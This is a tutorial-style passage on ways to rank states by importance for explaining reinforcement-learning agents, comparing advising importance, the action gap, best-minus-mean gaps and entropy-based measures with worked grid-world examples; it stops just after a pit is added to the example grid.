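# Advising importance and the action gap: ranking states to explain value-based reinforcement-learning agents

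## Action values and the idea of an important state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run.

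Many agents pursue that aim by estimating how much reward will follow each available action. These estimates determine what the agent does, and people can also use them to study it. The difference between two estimates in the same state is a rough measure of how much the choice there matters. Scores of this kind are called *state importance*. *Advising importance* is the best action's value minus the worst action's value, and the *action gap* is the best action's value minus the second best's.

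### One cell and four numbers

A grid world is a board of square cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In one example, the agent is in a cell with a wall above it, a pit directly below, open floor to the left, and the goal two cells to the right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, entering the pit gives −1, and either one ends the run. Every other move gives 0, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

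Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. An *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a specified policy, called the *continuation policy*. If the agent plays perfectly after its first move, the four action values in this cell are as follows.

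| First move | What follows | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The agent reaches the goal on its second move | 0.9 |
| Up | The agent hits the wall and reaches the goal on its third move | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Left | The agent turns round and reaches the goal on its fourth move | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Down | The agent falls into the pit at once | −1 |

An action's value can depend heavily on the continuation policy. Left is worth 0.729 only because the agent turns round immediately afterwards. An agent that always went left would end up against the far wall and earn nothing.

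Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate the same point with an endless supply of cake. Eating a slice gives a reward of 1 but has an even chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently, while abstaining gives 0. They set the numbers so that eating once and then always abstaining has a value of −ε, slightly below zero. This is the optimal action value of eating. Eating at every opportunity has a value of −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about 1.8 times as bad at γ = 0.9. In general, the optimal value of a poor action is the expected return from making one mistake and then acting optimally.

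### How an agent comes by its values

A value-based agent learns action values and acts by taking the largest, which researchers call acting greedily. The simplest kind uses tabular Q-learning: it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and corrects an entry after each move. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

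where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that one correction removes.

The table starts at zero, and α is 0.5. From the cell next to the goal, the agent moves right and receives 1, so the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. On a later run, it moves right from our cell. It receives no reward, but the best entry in the next cell is now 0.5, so the entry for moving right from our cell becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With enough repetition, this entry climbs to 0.9. The agent must also try a random action now and then, or it might never learn about the pit.

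Tables soon become impractical. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses a version of Pac-Man whose maze has 1,293 distinct locations, and a full state also records the four ghosts' positions and which pellets remain. The agents therefore compute action values as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest food pellet after a given move. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that approximates the action values. In either case the values are estimates, and errors in them carry over to the importance scores. Other reinforcement-learning agents learn a policy without action values, so someone has to estimate the values separately before calculating importance scores.

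A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest value, however small the margin. It moves right in our cell because 0.9 is the largest of the four values, and it would do the same if the second-largest were 0.8999. We therefore need the action values, not just the agent's moves, to tell whether a decision was close.

### When the choice does not matter

Torrey and Taylor start from the observation that at some moments in a game the right move wins or the wrong one loses, while at others any move will do. If every action in a state has the same value, the agent's choice makes no difference and the state is unimportant. The simplest example is a cell that walls cut off from both the goal and the pit, where all four actions have a value of 0.

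Our cell's advising importance is 0.9 − (−1) = 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 that this reward scheme allows, but its action gap is only 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The two measures differ so much because one of the four moves is disastrous, while the other three all lead to the goal and differ only in how long they take. Raising γ to 0.99, so that delay barely reduces the return, shrinks the action gap to about 0.01 and raises advising importance to 1.99.

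When the agent acts optimally after the current action, the action gap equals the smallest loss in expected return that a single wrong action can cause, and advising importance equals the largest.

### Where the two measures came from

The older of the two goes back to Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. According to Torrey and Taylor, Clouse introduced the best-minus-worst subtraction to approximate how confident a learner was in a given state. He applied it to values the learner was still learning.

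Torrey and Taylor kept the formula but applied it to the final values of a trained agent, the teacher. The teacher watches a student learn the same task and may suggest an action only a fixed number of times. Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because they hoped such teachers might one day help human students, whose patience and attention are limited. The teacher could use all its advice on the first states the student meets or, as the researchers proposed, save it for states whose importance reaches a threshold.

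The best action value minus the worst means something different for a teacher than for a learner. After the two corrections above, the learner's action values for our cell are 0.225 for right and 0 for everything else, including down, because it has never fallen into the pit. The difference is 0.225, which mostly reflects how little the learner has tried so far. For a fully trained agent in the same cell, the difference is 1.9, because its value for down reflects the pit.

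Torrey and Taylor also plotted the teacher's scores over typical episodes. In Pac-Man, where one move can lose the game or earn a large reward, the scores showed periodic peaks. They also rose and fell in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and no single move wins or loses.

The idea of the action gap developed separately, in learning theory. Practitioners had noticed that agents often behave almost perfectly while their action values are still quite inaccurate. Farahmand set out to explain why in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011). He considered tasks with two actions and defined the gap as the absolute difference between their values. Once the error in each estimate is less than half the gap, the greedy choice is correct, and further accuracy doesn't improve the choice in that state. The same reasoning applies to the best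 and second-best of four actions, so in our cell, right remains the top-ranked action as long as the errors are below 0.045. Where the gap is very small, the agent may well pick the wrong action, but it then loses very little. Farahmand's slides illustrate both cases with pictures of food. One choice is easy even without knowing exactly how good each dish is, and in the other, picking the worse dish matters little.

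Farahmand's bound on lost reward depends on how common small gaps are. He assumed that the probability of meeting a state with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ (zeta) are constants of the task and a larger ζ means that near-ties are rarer. Under that assumption, and a further condition on which states the agent's policies lead it to, the reward an agent loses by acting on imperfect values is at most a constant times the largest value error raised to the power 1 + ζ. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In his example, a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the value error after k rounds of computation had shrunk roughly as γ^k, while the lost reward had shrunk faster, roughly as γ^(1.85k).

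If large gaps protect an agent from its own errors, an algorithm designer might try to widen them. Bellemare and colleagues did this by changing the learning rule. When an action leaves the agent in the same state, the new rule calculates the action's value as if the agent will take it again. In our cell, an agent that keeps moving up into the wall never leaves the cell, so the value of up falls from 0.81 to 0. Left, at 0.729, becomes the second-best action, and the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.171. The best action and its value don't change. Bellemare and colleagues added rules of this kind to DQN and tested them on 60 Atari games, where the altered agents significantly outperformed the original.

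That success also complicates using the action gap as an explanation. Two agents with the same task and the same best policy can have different action gaps because their designers chose different learning rules. In our cell, advising importance is the same under both rules, since down is worth −1 under either.

None of this work was meant to explain agents to people. In 2018, Dan Amir and Ofra Amir applied advising importance to explanation with HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that, according to Saulières, uses Clouse's measure to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show a viewer. Gap-like measures were being used in work on explanation by 2022 at the latest. In the doctoral thesis *On Actions that Matter*, Ferret (2022) treats explainability alongside credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a later reward, and argues that partial solutions to both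 amount to estimating how much individual actions matter. The thesis also covers the lazy-gap, a relative of the action gap for tasks in which the agent incurs a penalty each time it takes control from a default policy.

### Three meanings of "important"

People who call a state important may have any of three questions in mind.

A state can be called important if a mistake there would lose a lot of value. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea to train a classifier to copy the greedy action in each state, because a simple classifier cannot always copy every one. Suppose it can match the greedy action at only one of two junctions, where the action gaps are 1 and 0.01. A method that only counts errors would treat either choice as equally good. The paper's method weights each error by the action gap, so the classifier accepts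 the error at the junction where it loses only 0.01 in value.

Another question is whether the best action is much better than every other action. With two actions, this is the same as the first question because the second-best action is also the worst, so the theory of the action gap could move between the two questions without trouble. With four actions, the questions can have different answers. In our cell, one action is much worse than the best, but the second-best is almost as good. Advising importance, the difference in value between the best and worst actions, is therefore large, while the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best, is small.

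Neither score predicts where an agent will make mistakes. Farahmand and colleagues point out that when the gap is large, confusing the two actions loses more value but is also less likely. A well-trained agent may therefore easily handle a state that ranks near the top by action gap.

Advising importance does not measure whether the agent must pass through a state to succeed. Suppose a doorway is the only route between two rooms, with the goal five moves beyond it and no pits. Going forward is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and stepping back and returning is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Advising importance is therefore about 0.12, a small fraction of the score beside the pit, even though no run can succeed without crossing the doorway. A cell next to a pit in a far corner can score much higher even if no sensible route passes through it.

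Finding the necessary states requires a different kind of method. Saulières describes 2020 work by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati that summarises a policy as a partially ordered set of landmarks, which are milestones the agent seeks to reach. Saulières groups it under "critical states" with methods that do use action values, and notes that the definition of a critical state varies between papers.

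All three questions are about states. Much of the work in explainable machine learning instead tries to identify which parts of an input led to an output. SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, adapts a technique from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a coalition. It estimates how much each input feature contributes by comparing results with and without that feature across many combinations of the others. When the method is applied to an agent, the input is a state and the output is an action. For a Pac-Man agent, a ranking of states would pick out the moment at a junction when a ghost was closing in. Feature attribution would estimate how much the ghost's distance, compared with the distance to the nearest pellet, contributed to the agent's choice of turn at that moment.

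## Choosing a formula for state importance

To rank states, we need a formula that turns the list of action values in each state into a single number. Some information is lost on the way, and the formulas differ in what they keep. Three of them start from the best value and subtract something. In a state s with n available actions:

- Advising importance = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)
- Action gap = max Q(s,a) − the largest value left after removing one best action
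- Best-minus-mean gap = max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-minus-mean gap in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* to show people the few states that best reveal what a robot has learned. They define a critical state as one in which acting randomly is much worse than acting optimally, and they count a state as critical when the gap exceeds a threshold. The mean is the expected value of a move chosen uniformly at random, so the gap is the expected loss from making one such move and then returning to the continuation policy. In the cell beside the pit, the gap is 0.54, between the action gap of 0.09 and the advising importance of 1.9.

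The definition of the action gap needs care when actions tie. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, remove the best action and take the maximum of the rest, so two equally good actions give a gap of zero. Someone who instead subtracted the next *different* value would get another number, and sometimes a very different one. (Their own lazy-gap replaces the plain average with an average under a default policy.)

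### Three states in three different orders

Suppose an agent can meet three states, each with four actions, and the best action is worth 10 in all of them.

| State | Action values | Advising importance | Action gap | Best-minus-mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, 9.8, −90 | 100 | 0.1 | 25.075 |
| B | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Advising importance orders them A, C, B. The action gap gives B, A, C, and the best-minus-mean gap gives A, B, C.

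State A has one disastrous action. Advising importance ranks A far ahead because the worst value alone sets the score, which would still be 100 with fifty good actions instead of three. The action gap doesn't depend on the disastrous action's value. It is the 0.1 that an agent loses by confusing the top two actions in A, and it would still be 0.1 if the −90 were −9,000.

State B has one good action, and every other action's value is 8 lower, so the action gap ranks B first. Advising importance ranks it last because A and C each have an action whose value is more than 8 below that of the state's best action.

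In C, two actions tie for best, so the action gap is zero, the same score as a state where the choice of action makes no difference. But half the available actions in C lose 10. Farahmand and colleagues leave exact ties out of their assumption about how common small gaps are. This is harmless in the two-action tasks they analyse, because if both actions are equally good, the agent can't make a mistake. With four actions, the gap can be zero even when some actions lose a lot. Subtracting the next distinct value from the best would give C a score of 10 and move it from last place to first.

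Which ranking is useful depends on how mistakes happen. Suppose an agent takes its best action except on a small fraction ε of moves, when it picks at random from all the actions. Its expected loss from the random moves, per visit to a state, is ε times the best-minus-mean gap, if it then acts as before. At ε = 0.05, the loss is about 1.25 in A and 0.3 in B.

An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best would have to misjudge the difference between two actions by 100 to choose the disaster in A, but an error of just over 0.1 is enough to make it choose the second-best action. The action gap is therefore the relevant measure for such an agent. Advising importance suits someone worried about the worst that could happen if a careless beginner took control, which is close to the teaching problem that Torrey and Taylor had in mind.

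### How far the formulas can disagree

The best-minus-mean gap always lies between fixed fractions of the other two. Write the values in descending order as q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. Then

q₁ − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)/n = [(q₁ − q₂) + (q₁ − q₃) + … + (q₁ − qₙ)]/n.

The bracket holds n − 1 differences. Each is at least the action gap, q₁ − q₂, and at most the advising importance, q₁ − qₙ. Therefore

(n − 1)/n × action gap ≤ best-minus-mean gap ≤ (n − 1)/n × advising importance.

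With four actions, the fraction is ¾. For A, the limits are therefore 0.075 and 75, and the actual value is 25.075. For B, both limits are 6 because all the alternatives are equally bad.

With two actions, the best-minus-mean gap is half the difference between the two actions' values, and the other two scores equal the full difference. All three formulas therefore rank states identically, so the choice of formula matters only with three or more actions.

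The worst action alone contributes 1/n of the advising importance to the best-minus-mean gap, which in A is 25 out of 25.075. Huang and colleagues describe a critical state as one where a few actions have high values and most have mediocre or low ones. This fits B much better than A, where three of the four actions are fine. Their formula still ranks A first, because a quarter of A's huge loss exceeds the average loss in B. B would rank first if A's worst action were worth more than −13.7 instead of −90. At −10, for example, A's gap would fall to 5.075.

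More actions dilute a single disaster further. Among 100 actions, one that loses 100 adds only 1 to the best-minus-mean gap.

### Measuring the spread of all the values

A year after proposing their version of advising importance, Torrey and Taylor returned to it with three colleagues. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, object that the range from best to worst says nothing about the values in between. They propose two replacements. With m as the mean of the n action values in the state:

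- Variance-based importance = (1/n) Σ (Q(s,a) − m)²
- Absolute-deviation importance = (1/n) Σ |Q(s,a) − m|

The variance and absolute deviation formulas both divide by n, the number of actions, and neither takes a square root. Taylor and colleagues offer the absolute deviation because squaring gives extra weight to extreme values and makes the threshold for giving advice harder to tune. In state A, the disastrous action accounts for three quarters of the variance but only half of the absolute deviation.

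| State | Variance | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,871 | 37.5 |
| B | 12 | 3 |
| C | 25 | 5 |

Both measures order the states A, C, B, as advising importance does, but they separate some states that the range cannot. For example, the values (9, 6, 3, 0) and (9, 9, 9, 0) have the same range, but their variances are 11.25 and about 15.2.

However, (9, 0, 0, 0) also has a variance of about 15.2, and the same absolute deviation as (9, 9, 9, 0). Measures of spread stay the same when high and low values are swapped, so they cannot distinguish a state with a single bad action from one with a single good action. The best-minus-mean gap can, because it is 2.25 for (9, 9, 9, 0) and 6.75 for (9, 0, 0, 0). That distinction seems more useful for explaining an agent to somebody than the one the variance adds.

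### Changes to the rewards that leave the ranking alone

Designers can often write different rewards for the same task, and a ranking that changed with every rewrite would mostly reflect the designer's habits. Two kinds of reward change leave the ranking the same under all five formulas.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies all the action values by k and leaves the agent's best actions unchanged. The differences between action values and their absolute deviation are also multiplied by k, and their variance by k². The order of the states doesn't change, but any fixed threshold has to change with the rewards.

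The other safe change is *potential-based shaping*, which designers use to give an agent intermediate hints. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines shaping so that terminal states, where a run ends, must have a potential of zero.

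To see what this does to action values, add up the bonuses over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The value of every action in s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, whatever happens next. If state A has a potential of 50, its action values become −40, −40.1, −40.2 and −140, and all its importance scores stay the same.

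The converse nearly holds too. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, and all five formulas can be calculated from advantages alone. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions that give the same optimal advantages everywhere can differ only by shaping and by moving reward among possible next states without changing each move's expected reward. For example, if a move succeeds with probability 0.8, a reward of 1 for each success is equivalent in this sense to a reward of 0.8 for each attempt.

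Shaping can, however, change the scores of an agent whose training stops early. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it that started with Φ(s) added to each entry in its table, provided both have the same experiences. The differences between action values therefore match throughout training for these two learners, but they needn't match those of an unshaped learner that started from zero.

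### Step rewards, duplicate actions and missing actions

Designers often give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it hurry. In a task that never ends, a constant reward c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to every action value, so the differences between action values stay the same. We can view this reward as shaping with the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), in every state.

In a task that ends, the terminal state's potential must be zero, so the equivalence fails. A run of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. In an undiscounted example, state X offers two routes to a prize of 10, one taking 2 steps and the other 12, while state Y offers a choice between prizes of 10 and 7, each 2 steps away. Without a step penalty, X has an importance of 0 and Y an importance of 3. If each step costs 1, the values become 8 and −2 in X and 8 and 5 in Y, so X's importance rises to 10 while Y's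 stays at 3. Both states have only two actions, so no choice of formula prevents this reversal.

The penalty can also change the behavior the agent learns. In Taylor and colleagues' StarCraft task, a soldier fights one stronger enemy and loses 0.3 points per step. If it never engages, it scores −300 over the 1,000 steps allowed. Some agents learned to walk straight at the enemy and die quickly, scoring about −15, although a good attack from behind cover earns about 20. Importance scores computed from such an agent's values would largely reflect the penalty for staying alive.

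Some step penalties leave the ranking of states unchanged. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares rewards on a chain of 60 states where the agent moves left or right and the goal is at the right-hand end. With γ = 0.95, the smallest action gap, at the end farthest from the goal, was about 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. Every gap on the chain is 20 times as large with the penalty alone as with the goal reward alone, because 1/(1 − γ) is 20, so the order of the states is the same. The penalty has this effect because all runs end at the same goal and differ only in length. Comparing raw scores between tasks can mislead, since the scores here differ by a factor of 20 even though the best policy under both rewards is always to move right.

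Importance scores depend on the list of actions as well as the rewards. Adding a second copy of the best action to state B gives (10, 10, 2, 2, 2). The action gap falls from 8 to 0 and the best-minus-mean gap from 6 to 4.8, while advising importance stays at 8. Adding a copy of a bad action would raise the best-minus-mean gap to 6.4. Such duplicates are easy to create by accident. In the StarCraft task, the attack command makes the soldier shoot if the enemy is in range and otherwise walk towards it. Out of range, "attack" and "move towards the enemy" are therefore the same action, so the action gap is zero when approaching is best. A corner cell in a grid world also has two equivalent moves, one into each wall.

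In most Pac-Man states, maze walls block some of the four moves. A neural network may still produce values for the blocked moves, and these need to be removed before calculating importance. Advising importance is especially sensitive to them, since a single meaningless low value can determine the score.

Even with correct lists, the best-minus-mean gap gives higher scores to states with more choices. A corridor with values (10, 0) scores 5 and a junction with values (10, 0, 0, 0) scores 7.5, although a mistake loses 10 in either state. If we care about wrong turns, the simplest remedy is to average the loss over only the actions other than the best one, dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Both states then score 10.

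### When the agent has no action values

Many agents learn a policy that gives each action a probability, rather than learning action values. For agents that also learn a value for each state, Huang and colleagues suggest estimating the action values by trying each action for one step in a simulator and adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Any of the formulas can then be applied to these estimates.

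Importance can also be computed from the policy's action probabilities. The *entropy* of a policy in a state is −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities of the actions. It is 0 when the agent always takes the same action, and about 1.39 when it chooses among four actions with equal probability. Huang and colleagues propose low entropy as a sign of a critical state. They reason that an agent with a strong preference has learned that the choice matters.

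This reasoning depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that always takes its best action, even where the advantage is tiny, and then every state has low entropy. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy* training, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so the agent gives up the bonus only where acting randomly would lose it more reward. Even so, they found action values more reliable in practice, because a policy can exploit quirks of its environment to look random. For example, if the environment clips any command beyond a limit back to that limit, the policy can spread its choices over many excessive commands that all have the same effect.

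Applying entropy to A, B and C reveals a further weakness. Skalse and colleagues define a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β controls how strongly the policy favors better actions. Under this policy, the entropies are as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Order, lowest entropy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.28 | A, C, B |
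| 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.69 | B, C, A |
| 100 | 0.0005 | about 0 | 0.69 | B, A, C |

Ranking states by low entropy gives the same order as advising importance at β = 0.1 and the same order as the action gap at β = 100. At the lower β, the agent avoids only the disaster in A and otherwise chooses almost evenly, while at the higher β it distinguishes even 10 from 9.9. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so it can change the order by entropy even though it doesn't change the order under the value-based formulas. Agents trained with an entropy bonus follow a slightly different rule because their values include future bonuses, but the size of the bonus plays the same role as β.

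Low entropy is still used as a sign of importance. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) follows Huang and colleagues in using negative entropy as state importance. This is one of six criteria it combines to choose where an alternative course of action should branch off from the original.

### Why high entropy can also mark an important state

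Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, report an apparently opposite result. They train agents built on large language models to answer questions by searching the web, and want to concentrate the training on steps that affect the answer. To measure a state's *criticality*, they repeatedly sample the next action from the agent's policy. After each sampled action, the agent continues by always choosing the most probable text. Criticality is the standard deviation of the final rewards.

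Shen and colleagues measured this in 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks. In more than half of the states, resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about a tenth, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that means the agent succeeded with between 20% and 80% of its sampled actions in those states. The high-criticality states had higher entropy than the low-criticality ones (p = 0.002), and the researchers then used entropy, which takes less computation, as a substitute for the sampling.

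The two findings are compatible because criticality as Shen and colleagues define it depends on what the agent is likely to do. In the cell beside the pit, a trained agent that moves right every time has an entropy of 0. The state is critical by Huang and colleagues' definition, and its advising importance is also high, but its criticality by Shen and colleagues' definition is 0 because every sample leads to the goal. An agent that moves right half the time and down into the pit the other half has an entropy of 0.69 there, and its final rewards of 1 and −1 have a standard deviation of 1, the highest possible in this task.

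Criticality would equal the square root of Taylor and colleagues' variance if the policy chose evenly among all actions and the task were deterministic and undiscounted. It differs by weighting actions by the agent's own probabilities of choosing them. This weighting suits training, because an agent that already avoids the pit has little left to learn in that cell. But the cell is still worth showing to a person deciding whether to trust the agent near pits.

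The agents also differ in why they act randomly. Training rewards a maximum-entropy agent for acting randomly wherever this is harmless, so the randomness that remains after training suggests that the agent is indifferent between actions. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, interpret randomness in a language model as difficulty choosing among plausible options.

Even there, entropy is only a rough guide. The effect size, a Cliff's δ of 0.42, means that a random high-criticality state has greater entropy than a random low-criticality state about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. An action in that setting is also a whole passage of text, and two differently worded searches may return the same page. Such near-duplicates raise the entropy without affecting the answer.

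### Multiplying the value difference by another term

Clifford and others set out to rank whole *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions in a run, and decided that advising importance was not enough. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, argue that a state with a large difference between best and worst is less critical if the agent has several good options than if one action is decisively better. This is the contrast between A and B. Their score for taking action a in state s is

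I(s,a) = [max Q(s,·) − min Q(s,·)] × R(s,a),

where R(s,a) is an additional term, not the reward. A trajectory's importance is the average of this score over its steps. They tried several versions of R:

- *Relative value*: the chosen action's value minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation of the values in that state.
- *Confidence*: 1 − H/ln n, where H is the policy's entropy. It is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0 for one that chooses evenly.
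- *Goal proximity*: the value of the state, V(s), as a measure of closeness to the goal. One version rescales it to lie between its known minimum and maximum, and another uses |V(s)/V(final state)|.
- *Bellman error*: the absolute difference between Q(s,a) and the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state and action.

If the agent takes the best action, the relative-value term changes the scores of A, B and C to about 58, 13.9 and 10. The order is now A, B, C, so the term corrects for the several good actions in A, but not enough to put B first. Goal proximity doesn't change the order because all three states have a value of 10, so it multiplies their scores by the same number. Clifford and colleagues still prefer the version with goal proximity, based on their experiments. It favours states with a high expected return, which are not necessarily states where one action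 stands out.

Goal proximity is also not protected against reward shaping. Potential-based shaping changes V(s) by an amount that depends on the state, so two agents with identical advantages and behaviour can receive different scores. Negative rewards can make the ratio fall as the agent approaches the goal. In an undiscounted task with a reward of −1 per step, V is −20 when the goal is 20 steps away and −1 when it is one step away. If the state one step away is the final state, the ratio is 20 in the first case and 1 in the second.

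The Bellman-error term is also odd because it is always zero in a deterministic task with perfectly accurate values, so every state would score zero. In practice, this version gives weight to states where the agent's estimates are inconsistent with each other, which may be worth knowing but isn't importance in any of the senses above.

The trajectory score averages importance over the steps, so it picks out runs in which much is at stake throughout and can miss a run with a single dangerous moment. For example, a run of 100 steps with one state like A and 99 states of zero importance has an average advising importance of 1, while a run that stays in states like B averages 8.

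### Matching the formula to the question

For an agent with reliable action values, it is worth computing both advising importance and the action gap. Both come from the same list of action values, and comparing them makes a state like A easy to recognise. The other scores suit narrower purposes.

| Question | Score | Order of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the worst single action cost here? | Advising importance | A, C, B |
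| Is one action clearly better than every other? | Action gap | B, A, C |
| How much would one random move cost on average? | Best-minus-mean gap | A, B, C |
| How widely do all the action values vary? | Variance or absolute deviation | A, C, B |
| Where does the agent have a strong preference? | Low policy entropy, after maximum-entropy training | Depends on the strength of the entropy bonus |
| Where does the agent's own indecision change the outcome? | Standard deviation of the final reward over sampled actions | Depends on the agent's policy |
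| Which runs combine high stakes with closeness to the goal? | Value difference × goal proximity, averaged over the run | Ranks runs, not single states |

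## Computing and drawing an importance map of a small grid world

An importance map colours each cell of a grid world by its state importance. If we know the rules of a small world, we can calculate the action values exactly, so learning errors cannot distort the map. There are five steps:

1. List the states, and set aside those where a run ends, since the agent has no choice there.
2. Solve for the action values.
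3. Apply a formula, such as advising importance or the action gap, to the values in each state.
4. Choose a scale that turns scores into colours.
5. Draw the grid, and mark the cells that colour alone would misrepresent.

The standard method for the second step is *value iteration*. It stores one number V(s) per state, the value of the best action there, and sweeps through the states again and again. When moves have certain outcomes, each visit to a state replaces its number with

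V(s) ← max over a of [ r + γ V(s′) ],

with r and s′ as in the Q-learning rule. If outcomes are uncertain, the bracket becomes an average over them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, stops the sweeps once the largest change in a sweep falls below a small threshold. The action values are then Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′).

The threshold ψ needs to be much smaller than the importance scores. If the last sweep changed no value by more than ψ, each V(s) can still be off by ψγ/(1 − γ), which is 9ψ at γ = 0.9. With ψ = 0.001, an importance score could be wrong by about 0.016, enough to reorder neighbouring cells on the maps below. Lowering the threshold to one millionth adds almost no computing time on a small grid.

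### An open grid with one goal

The example grid world is a board of 4 by 4 cells with the goal in the top left corner. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, and γ is 0.9. The agent chooses a move in each of the 15 cells other than the goal. A cell's distance d from the goal is the number of rows down plus the number of columns across, which ranges from 1 beside the goal to 6 in the opposite corner.

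All values start at zero. If each sweep uses only the previous sweep's values, the first gives 1 to the two cells at distance 1, the second gives 0.9 to the three cells at distance 2, and the sixth reaches the far corner. A seventh changes nothing, so the method stops. Santana's version overwrites each old value as soon as it computes the new one, which can be faster. It gets every value in this grid right in the first sweep when it goes row by row from the goal's corner.

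The best value at distance d is γ^(d−1), because the reward arrives on move d. The other moves follow from it:

- A step towards the goal is worth γ^(d−1).
- A bump into the wall wastes one move and is worth γ^d.
- A step away wastes two moves and is worth γ^(d+1).

Advising importance is therefore γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1), or γ^(d−1)(1 − γ²), wherever the agent can step away from the goal. The far corner is the only state where bumping into a wall is the worst move, and advising importance there is γ⁵(1 − γ).

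| Advising importance | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Goal | 0.190 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| Row 2 | 0.190 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| Row 3 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| Row 4 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.059 |

The action gap gives a different map. In the goal's row and column, only one move brings the agent closer, and the second-best action is to bump into a wall and stay in place, so the gap is γ^(d−1)(1 − γ). Everywhere else, two moves bring the agent equally close, so the gap is zero.

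| Action gap | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Goal | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Row 2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the first map are higher near the goal only because γ^(d−1) shrinks with distance. The agent doesn't have to be more careful there, since a step in the wrong direction wastes two moves wherever it happens. The factor γ^(d−1) is also the value of the state, so apart from the far corner, the map shows state values multiplied by 0.19.

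The state with the highest value can also have zero importance. Santana works through a 5 by 5 grid, adapted from a textbook, where every action in one special cell moves the agent to the same place and earns 10. At γ = 0.9, that cell has the highest value in the grid, 24.42, but its importance is zero under any of the formulas because all its actions have the same result. It would therefore be the brightest cell on a heat map of values and blank on an importance map. The cell directly below it has a lower value, 21.98, but an advising importance of about 4.2, since the agent there can step into the special cell or walk away from it.

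### Adding a pit

We now add a pit in row 2, column 2, diagonally next to the goal. Falling in gives −1 and ends the run. Every other cell still has a route to the goal as short as before, so the best values don't change, and the scores change only in the four cells beside the pit.

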